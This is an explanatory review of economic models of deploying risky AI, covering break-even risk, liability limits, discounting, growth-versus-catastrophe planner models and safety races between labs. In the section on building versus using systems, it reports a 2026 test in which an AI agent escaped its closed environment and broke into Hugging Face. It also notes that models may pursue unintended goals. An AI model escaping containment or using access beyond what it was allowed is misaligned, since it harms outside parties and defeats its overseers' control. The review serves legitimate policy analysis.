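# When firms and governments deploy risky AI for the gains of automation: models and evidence

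## The basic decision: gains now, possible harm later, and who bears it

Firms and governments automate work to save money, earn more or gain an advantage over rivals. A bank that uses an AI model to draft letters to customers pays less for each letter. A software company can sell a product that nobody could build a year earlier, and an army that plans faster than its opponent has an advantage that is hard to value in money. Most of these gains begin soon after the system is deployed, and they go mainly to the organisation that uses it and to its customers.

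If a capable system malfunctions or someone misuses it, the damage may come years later and fall on people who never dealt with the firm. An organisation can therefore profit from using a system before anyone knows whether it is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats this as a market failure because private actors have less reason to spend on safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Governments may face a similar trade-off when they believe other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

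Deployment risk is the chance that putting a system into use, or building it for use, causes serious harm. Much of the argument concerns tail risk, meaning harm that is unlikely in any one period but very large if it happens.

### Building a system and using it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that powerful models, unlike most products, can do harm before customers get them. Crash tests before sale catch most of a car's important dangers because the car isn't on the road yet. But thieves may steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Employees may misuse the model in secret, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended while the company is still training it or using it internally. A company can end the risk from its customers by withdrawing a product,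 but a trained model's weights remain worth stealing even if nobody uses them.

An incident in July 2026 fits this description. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models in a closed environment with limited internet access. The German broadcaster DW reported that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) stressed that this was a safety test on unreleased models. The test therefore harmed an outside firm before OpenAI had sold the models to anyone.

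Laws differ in which AI risks they cover. California's SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" for risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*). According to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers cases like the Hugging Face breach. Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) reports that the EU could still open formal probes of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic in December 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

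By the time a firm decides whether to release a finished system, it has already spent the development money and taken on the risk that the system will be stolen. Neither counts against release any longer, so release can look attractive even if the project as a whole was not worth starting.

### The break-even rule

In the simplest model, one decision-maker chooses whether to deploy an AI system. Deployment brings a guaranteed gain, G, but with probability p it also causes a catastrophe with a loss of L. The gain exceeds the expected loss if G is greater than p × L. The break-even risk is therefore G divided by L, and the decision-maker prefers to deploy if p is below it.

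Suppose deployment earns a firm $2 billion and gives its customers another $8 billion in value beyond what they pay. A catastrophe would destroy the firm, which is worth $20 billion, and cost other people $200 billion. The firm compares its own $2 billion gain with its own $20 billion loss, so it breaks even at a 10% risk of catastrophe. Society would gain $10 billion or lose $220 billion, so it breaks even at a risk of about 4.5%.

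If the probability of catastrophe is between those two figures, the firm deploys even though society loses on average. At 7%, the firm expects to lose $1.4 billion through the catastrophe, so its expected net gain is $0.6 billion. Its customers gain $8 billion, but the expected loss to everyone else is $14 billion. Society's expected net loss is therefore $5.4 billion, although the firm's managers have calculated their own gains and losses correctly.

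An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. The risk externality is the part of the expected harm that falls on others, here $14 billion out of $15.4 billion. The customers' $8 billion is a benefit that the firm does not collect, so it is an externality too. A firm that considers only its own gains and losses can therefore take too much risk or too little, depending on whether the harms or the benefits it leaves out are larger.

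Under the rule as stated, the firm keeps its $2 billion even if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe also wiped out the gain, the break-even risk would be G/(G + L), or 9.1% for the firm and 4.3% for society. The correction is small when the possible loss is much larger than the gain.

A more serious simplification is treating p as a known number. For a new technology, p is an estimate. If the true probability is 7% and the managers believe it is 3%, they will deploy, believing that society benefits, because 3% is below society's limit too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects such errors to be common among developers in the AI industry, which is young and has many start-ups and confident founders. Trout also points to the winner's curse: if several developers estimate the same danger, the one that goes ahead is likely to be one that underestimated it.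 Changing who pays for the harm does not directly correct a wrong estimate, although it may give the firm a reason to examine the risk more carefully.

### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

When others bear the loss, the natural remedy is to make the firm compensate them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes the main limit of that remedy. A person or firm is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

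In Shavell's model an activity brings its owner a benefit b, precautions cost x, and an accident with probability p does harm ℓ. Society gains from the activity only if b exceeds x + pℓ. But the owner can lose only its assets y, which are smaller than ℓ, so it goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + py. It therefore takes up activities that it should leave alone and spends too little on care within them. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm it causes, an owner with few enough assets takes no care. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because an injurer can then avoid liability by taking proper care.

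The firm in the example is judgment-proof because the catastrophe destroys it. It would have nothing left to pay a $200 billion court judgment, so its break-even risk stays at 10%. A fully liable firm with unlimited funds would face a loss of $220 billion against a gain of $2 billion, and its break-even risk would be 0.9%. That is below society's 4.5% because the firm would pay for all of the harm but collect only a fifth of the benefit. Full liability would then block some deployments that are worth having, unless the firm could charge its customers more.

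Insurance could in principle cover the harm that the firm cannot pay for, but few judgment-proof firms will buy it voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's example, an owner with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on such losses. If the law made insurance compulsory, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover against a harm with a 7% probability would be $14 billion, and the firm would not deploy. But no such policy is on sale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers can cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars and describes much larger ones as nearly uninsurable.

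Trout takes an opposing theoretical argument from the economist Randolph Beard. A firm near the limit of what it can pay funds precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise have received, so precautions are cheap for the firm and it may even spend too much on them. Trout notes that this effect matters less when harm is less likely, so it gives little reassurance about tail risk. Studies of environmental damage that Trout reviews found that firms behaved much as Shavell predicted.

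### Harm that comes later

The calculation so far assumes that the gain and the loss arrive at the same time. Most people and firms value a future dollar less than a dollar today, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which its value shrinks. At 10% a year, a loss 15 years away is divided by 1.1 to the power of 15, or about 4.18, so the firm's $20 billion loss is equivalent to $4.8 billion today. Dividing the $2 billion gain by $4.8 billion raises the break-even risk from 10% to about 42%. With a delay of a little over 24 years, the break-even risk reaches 100%, so the firm would deploy even if catastrophe were certain.

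A government that discounted at 2% a year would react much less to the same delay, with society's break-even risk rising from 4.5% to about 6.1%. Discounting thus widens the gap between firm and society when firms are more impatient. That is a common assumption, but it may not hold, since a minister who faces an election next year may be more impatient than a family that owns a company.

The date of a catastrophe is rarely known in advance, so models of danger over time use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year gives a 14% chance of catastrophe within 15 years. If the hazard rate is h and the discount rate is r, the expected loss in present terms is L × h/(h + r). For the firm, which discounts at 10%, a single gain of $2 billion justifies a permanent hazard rate of up to 1.1% a year.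 For society, which discounts at 2%, the limit is about 0.1% a year. If a constant hazard rate lasts for ever, the catastrophe will eventually happen, and the firm accepts this only because the likely date is far enough away.

### Waiting, and rivals who may not wait

The break-even rule assumes the firm must deploy now or never, but real firms can usually test for longer. Suppose the firm knows only that p is either 2% or 18%, with even chances, and that a year of testing would settle which. Deploying today is worth nothing on average, because the expected loss equals the $2 billion gain. If the firm waits and deploys only if p is 2%, it has an even chance of gaining $1.6 billion, net of expected losses, a year from now. That chance is worth about $0.7 billion today, so the firm does better by testing first even if it considers only its own gains and losses.

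A competitor can destroy that value, because a firm that waits may lose the first-mover prize, the extra profit or power that goes with being first. Rivalry also reduces the expected loss that restraint can prevent. Let q be the chance that a rival will deploy a system with the same flaw whatever the firm does. Restraint then prevents the catastrophe only in the remaining cases, so the break-even risk becomes G / [(1 − q) × L]. If q is 50%, the break-even risk doubles to 20%, and if q is 90%, it rises to 100%. If the rival is certain to deploy, restraint prevents no loss and there is no limit on the risk the firm will accept.

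This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two systems fail together. If they fail independently, the firm's own system adds to the total danger even when the rival is certain to deploy, and the firm's break-even risk rises only from 10% to about 11.3%. Whether "they will do it anyway" is a good argument therefore depends largely on whether competing systems share their dangerous flaws.

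Game theorists describe the outcome of such a contest as an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two copies of the firm compete, with a shared flaw and a 15% probability of catastrophe. If both deploy, each expects to lose $1 billion. If only one stepped back, it would give up its $2 billion gain and still face the risk of catastrophe, for an expected loss of $3 billion, so both carry on. If both wait, neither loses anything, and neither would gain by deploying alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

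Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race that is already under way, in which the second to arrive gets almost nothing. The harm from a catastrophe enters both players' payoffs identically and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe does not slow either player down. Unlike an ordinary polluter, who ignores harm because it falls on somebody else, these players race even though they would suffer the harm themselves.

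### What each kind of evidence can show

No model can settle whether a real company is in that position. A model shows what follows if G, L, p and the rules of the game are as its builder set them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the result of a race model, so the effect of competition on safety needs evidence from the setting in question.

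Experiments can supply some of this. A researcher who randomly assigns people to conditions that differ in one respect, such as the size of the prize, can tell what caused the difference in their choices. However, the stakes are usually small, and the researcher often tells participants the odds, which the head of an AI company does not know.

When a change in the law makes some firms pay for harm and leaves others alone, economists can compare the two groups before and after to see how firms respond when real money is at stake. This only works if accidents, or at least precautions, are frequent enough to count, so it can't be used to study a $200 billion catastrophe that has never happened.

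Internal records such as memos and emails are the most direct evidence of the decision. They can show what probability of harm the managers had in mind, whose losses they counted and how much they worried about a rival. Most of these records become public through lawsuits and official inquiries after something has gone wrong, so outsiders seldom see the records of firms that considered similar odds and held back.

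## Models of a single decision-maker weighing growth against catastrophe

Economists often study a social choice by imagining a planner, a single decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses and has the power to act on the result. A planner has no rivals and cannot push losses onto outsiders, so the risk externality disappears. The models in this section are therefore about how much danger a society should accept in return for faster growth.

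### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the planner chooses only how many years, T, to run an AI system. While it runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and a catastrophe that kills everyone occurs at hazard rate h. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger come at once. The probability of survival is then e^(−hT), and survivors consume e^(gT) times today's level forever.

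Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. One more year of AI raises utility by g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It also brings an expected loss of h × u(c). The planner stops when the two are equal:

u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g / h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v, its current level in the United States, at 6, because a year of life there is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

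With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises from v to v + gT after T years of AI. Setting that equal to g/h gives

T = 1/h − v/g

For growth of 10% a year, a hazard rate of 1% and v = 6, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the probability of survival is e^(−0.4), about 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for the higher consumption. Jones reports the same figures.

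If the hazard rate is 2%, the formula gives minus 10 years, so the planner never starts. The planner's decision changes at a hazard rate of g/v, or about 1.7%. Both of Jones's hazard rates are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real one precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.7%.

### Why risk aversion reverses the answer

The coefficient of risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. If γ is 2 and c is consumption as a multiple of today's, Jones's utility function becomes 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today and cannot rise above 7, however rich people become. A year of life is then worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% above today's level. At a hazard rate of 1%, the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years, compared with 40 under logarithmic utility,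 and accepts a total risk of 4%.

The ceiling on utility limits the acceptable risk even if AI could make consumption infinite. Rising immediately from 6 to the ceiling of 7 would justify a one-time risk of one in seven, about 14%, if utility would otherwise stay at 6 forever. Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would deliver part of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to 7.1%. If AI instead raises growth to 10% a year, the break-even risk is 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and most estimates of individual risk aversion put γ above 1.

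Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much stricter limits. With γ at 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. With γ at 2, the limit is about 0.001%. Much of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life. They set utility to zero at a bare minimum of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones's figure of 6 comes from the values that economists estimate for avoiding ordinary deaths, so it is the better guide to how people trade money against danger. It may still be a poor guide to extinction, because there are no market data on what people would pay to avoid it.

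### Longer lives

AI that speeds up science might also cure diseases. Jones's second model therefore lets AI halve the mortality rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 29.0% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

After allowing for births and deaths, the planner in this model discounts future wellbeing at 2% a year, so a constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth 50 times its yearly amount. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises that value to 67 times the yearly amount, a third more. For that gain alone, the planner would break even at a one-in-four risk of losing everything. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the risk the planner accepts. Even a very cautious planner accepts the gamble, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does.

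Part of the gain from lower mortality comes from additional people, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed and the population therefore grows faster forever. As a check, Jones describes a world where the same number of people are born each year but each lives twice as long. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 50% to reach that world, but it also has twice as many people alive at any time.

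The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. As Jones acknowledges, many people consider extinction worse, and their limits on acceptable risk would be lower. Crediting the gamble with the whole medical gain is also questionable, because if researchers could halve mortality with safer, narrower AI systems, only the years gained by halving it sooner would count in favour of the dangerous one.

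### Waiting and learning

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. An extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly existential risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With growth of 30% a year under AI, the pause reduces expected welfare in most of the cases considered, because it delays that growth. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people grow richer, and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%.

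The case for delay is stronger when the planner does not know how dangerous the technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of that risk. In the paper's worked example, the planner initially believes there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

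A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. The planner therefore begins with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the adopting sectors would be unable to abandon the technology and that the damage from a disaster would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

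Faster progress slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows by 2.6% a year costs $71 in present terms. If it grows by 3.8%, it costs $500. The benefits grow too, but the planner can collect most of them even after a delay, while a stuck sector cannot escape the damage. The example exaggerates the effect somewhat because 3.8% is very close to the discount rate. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster progress speeds up adoption.

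Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. If some dangers appear only when the technology is used, society learns less by waiting, and it may be better to experiment in a few sectors where mistakes are reversible.

When firms make the choice in this model, the risk externality leads them to adopt too early. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, since AI disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would correct both problems, while a uniform tax would delay adoption without changing the order. A regulator could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has proved relatively safe, but would need some idea of where the damage would be greatest.

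### When faster growth lowers total risk

In Jones's model, the planner faces no risk once the AI is off. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that the world already has technologies that could destroy it. If the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, total risk depends on how long the world spends at each level.

Suppose the next 50 years of progress carry a hazard rate of 1% a year and the world is safe afterwards. The probability of survival is then e^(−0.5), or 61%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the probability rises to 78%. If progress stopped halfway, the world would keep facing the 1% hazard every year and would eventually be destroyed.

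This argument works only if there is reason to expect safety later on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that rising wealth provides one. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so a planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. David Thorstad objected, according to a *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, that an earlier version tied the danger to consumption, when technology is the more likely source of the worst risks. The 2024 version answers that objection by having technology itself raise the hazard rate, but the fall in risk still depends on the government responding well.

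Acceleration does not always help, because some of the danger may come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each risky experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Faster growth raises this kind of risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, according to a passage from the paper's later version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

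Safety measures may also fail to keep up with technology. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, the hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time and the divisor represents policies and tools that improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the yearly hazards add up to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, they add up to infinity and the chance of survival is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI alone, because a company can build more capable models without speeding up lawmaking or safety research.

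### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much consumption people should give up to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

In the baseline case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, although it is zero in a third of them.

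The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, yet it removes only a third of a risk whose complete removal is worth $100,000. The calculation, in a March 2025 draft, appears to compare one year of lost consumption with the safety gained from ten years of spending. By Jones's own approximation, the first dollar spent returns about $3 in expected benefit. Counting all ten years of cost reduces that to 30 cents, so the planner should spend nothing.

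At a risk of 5%, the lower of the median answers Jones takes from a survey of AI researchers, the first dollar spent on safety returns $1.50, so spending is worthwhile again. A large safety budget is therefore justified only if the risk is several percent, there is a cheaper way to reduce it, or the decision-maker gives some weight to future generations, whom the baseline leaves out.

### People now alive and people not yet born

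Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom argues that for them, building AI far beyond human ability is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because they will all die eventually if nothing changes, and forgoing it would not make them safe. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's line "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", a reply to those who say that building such a system would kill everyone.

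Counted in expected years of life, this reasoning justifies very large risks. If people have 40 years left on average and success would give them 1,400, they break even at about a 97% chance of catastrophe. But the same calculation would also justify killing 97% of the population for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, so expected years of life cannot be the only thing that matters, even to someone who ignores future generations.

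Delay is harmful on this view because people die while they wait. If about 1% of the population dies each year and the risk of catastrophe is fairly low, another year of safety work must reduce that risk by roughly one percentage point to be worthwhile. Bostrom concludes that in many cases the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That makes sense if researchers can reduce the risk much faster once they have the finished system to study. Ordinary medical progress would strengthen the case for waiting, since fewer people would die in the meantime. In the posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that an overall judgement would have to include other factors.

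A planner who does count future people must choose a discount rate for their wellbeing, known as the social discount rate. Critics of discounting argue that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them. At 3% a year, one life today counts for as much as about 7,000 lives 300 years from now. Governments commonly use rates between 2% and 4%. Part of that reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer, which the utility functions in these models already take into account, so the dispute is about the rest of the rate.

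Defenders of discounting can point out that future people may never exist. Without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so a planner could justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny improvement in the odds of reaching it. A democratic government may also think it should respect its voters' impatience, though it is unclear how impatient they are. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites experiments in which individuals discount at about 33% a year on average, while economists usually use about 5% in models of whole economies.

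A lower discount rate can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. Jones shows this in the model where AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. If mortality stays the same, lowering the rate reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, lowering the rate raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because success then brings longer lives to a very large number of future people.

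The danger of extinction can make people impatient. Growiec and Prettner consider a population of constant size whose members care about their descendants as much as themselves. One person's death does not reduce the value of the future, since a child takes that person's place, but extinction leaves no one to benefit. If people have no other reason for impatience, their discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction they believe they face. When that perceived risk rises from 0.1% to 2%, the present value of a permanent yearly benefit falls from 1,000 times its yearly amount to 50 times. People who think extinction is more likely therefore have less reason to invest in the future, including in measures to prevent extinction.

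Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the risk, and this exception is broad. If people discount the future by 1% a year for reasons other than the hazard, permanently ending a 2% yearly hazard adds 67 years' worth of benefits in present terms, while ending a 0.1% hazard adds only 9. The paradox applies to measures that reduce the danger briefly and leave most of it in place. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, similarly argues that estimates of the value of preventing one catastrophe are too high if they ignore the other risks that remain.

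### Nobody has the planner's job

In the earlier of their two papers, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision. They think these people are unusually willing to take existential risks and may also feel that competition forces them to. Their attitudes could matter a lot, since Jones's break-even risk for 10% growth is 35% when γ is close to 1 and 1.9% when it is 3. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says people in poor countries may accept more danger than people in rich ones because extra income is worth more to them. A planner model replaces all these attitudes with one utility function, so it can't show that the people who would refuse the gamble have agreed to it.

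The models are also of little use for predicting what a company will do, because the risk externality returns once AI labs make the choice, as Jones notes in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). The planner in Jones's first model can run AI for 4.5 years and then switch it off worldwide, but a company or government that reaches the same conclusion can switch off only its own systems, and its competitors may carry on.

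## Races decided in one move: how rivalry lowers spending on safety

A company that cannot stop its competitors has to decide how cautious it can be while they continue. The simplest models of that decision are one-move games, in which every competitor chooses its level of safety once, without seeing the others' choices.

### The fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

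A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between the teams. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team therefore does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader has 1.5, the follower has 1.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader took every precaution, it would score 0.5. The follower could beat that with a safety level just below 0.7, and it would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. Expecting this, the leader plans to cut its own safety, and the follower plans to cut further, until the follower has no precautions left to give up. The follower then scores 1.2, which the leader can match with a safety level of 0.3 (ties go to the leader). At this equilibrium, the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader has no reason to change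 its safety level, since more safety would lose it the race and less would add danger for no benefit.

If enmity is only 0.5, the follower values losing at half the leader's safety level, s. It gives up once overtaking would be worth no more than losing, which happens when s − 0.3 = 0.5s, or s = 0.6. The chance of disaster then falls to 40%. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1.

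To calculate the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is 2, a team that chooses complete safety gives up the equivalent of half the maximum capability. Their formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
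| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The first column shows most simply why extra teams add danger. If a team gives up 0.01 of safety, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, however many rivals it has. At enmity 1 and complete safety, this adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point, but only if the team wins. With two teams, it wins half the time, so the expected loss is also 0.005 and cutting safety gains it nothing. With five teams, it wins a fifth of the time and the expected loss is only 0.002, so all five keep cutting until their safety level is 0.4.

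The one exception is that adding teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risk, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

A team that knows nothing about its own position chooses its safety level for an average race. If it learns that it is weak, it has more reason to take risks. With two teams and enmity 1, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 would therefore choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80% risk of disaster if it won.

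When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because the team that is behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, and the difference grows with μ. When μ is 5, two bitter rivals run a 5% risk if each knows only its own capability and a 19% risk if each knows both. Public knowledge can be safer when μ and enmity are both low. If both are 0.5, two teams run a 78% risk with private knowledge and a 67% risk with public knowledge.

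Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm when it spreads. But they note that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

The result also depends on the assumption that the smallest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, so the one slightly behind may still win. Public information is then riskier than private information only if small leads are very likely to decide the outcome. Otherwise it mainly reveals that one side is far ahead, which leads both to compete less. AI research involves a good deal of luck, so the case for secrecy is weaker than the original model implies.

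The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also have correct beliefs about the range of capabilities their rivals may have, so they can't systematically overestimate a rival the way governments can. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb and later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Better information might have prevented that race from starting.

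### Sharing the winner's profits

Since enmity measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, a policy that narrows that gap should make the race safer. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

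Under the clause, the winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Every firm, including the losers, values a donated dollar less than a dollar it keeps, by a fraction d. If d is 0.3, a donated dollar is worth 70 cents. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), which is less than 1, so the winner chooses more safety.

In the race between teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chose a safety level of 0.3. If d is 0.3 and the firms pledge 77% of the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.3 and the leader chooses complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.77, because it gives up part of the prize but no longer has only a 30% chance of keeping any of it. The follower's rises from 0 to 0.54. Bova and colleagues find that firms often have more reason to join the pledge when the race is more dangerous, since they would otherwise probably lose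 the prize in a disaster.

The scheme's main weakness is that d may be too high. A company that cares only about its own profit gets nothing from a donation, so its d is close to 1 and it has no reason to join. In the two-team example, the leader would join as long as a donated dollar was worth at least 23 cents to it. In a typical race with two firms, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 2, firms would promise to donate everything only if they valued donated money at least about 60% as much as money they kept. The model also assumes the winner can divide the prize, which is more plausible for profits than for military or political power. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs it, so that nobody makes the sacrifice alone. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

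### More firms dividing the same resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives is higher.

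In a simple contest where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, adding firms raises the reward for speed and lowers the reward for a firm's own precautions. If one of two equal firms increases its speed by 1% of the total, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percentage points. One of ten equal firms would gain about 0.9 points, because its rivals account for more of the total speed. The safety a firm gives up on its own system matters only if that system arrives first, which happens half the time with two firms and a tenth of the time with ten.

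The fixed pool matters to this result. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead lets every lab keep its own computing power as others enter. If each lab also adds a fixed amount of danger at a given speed, each may slow down as more labs enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

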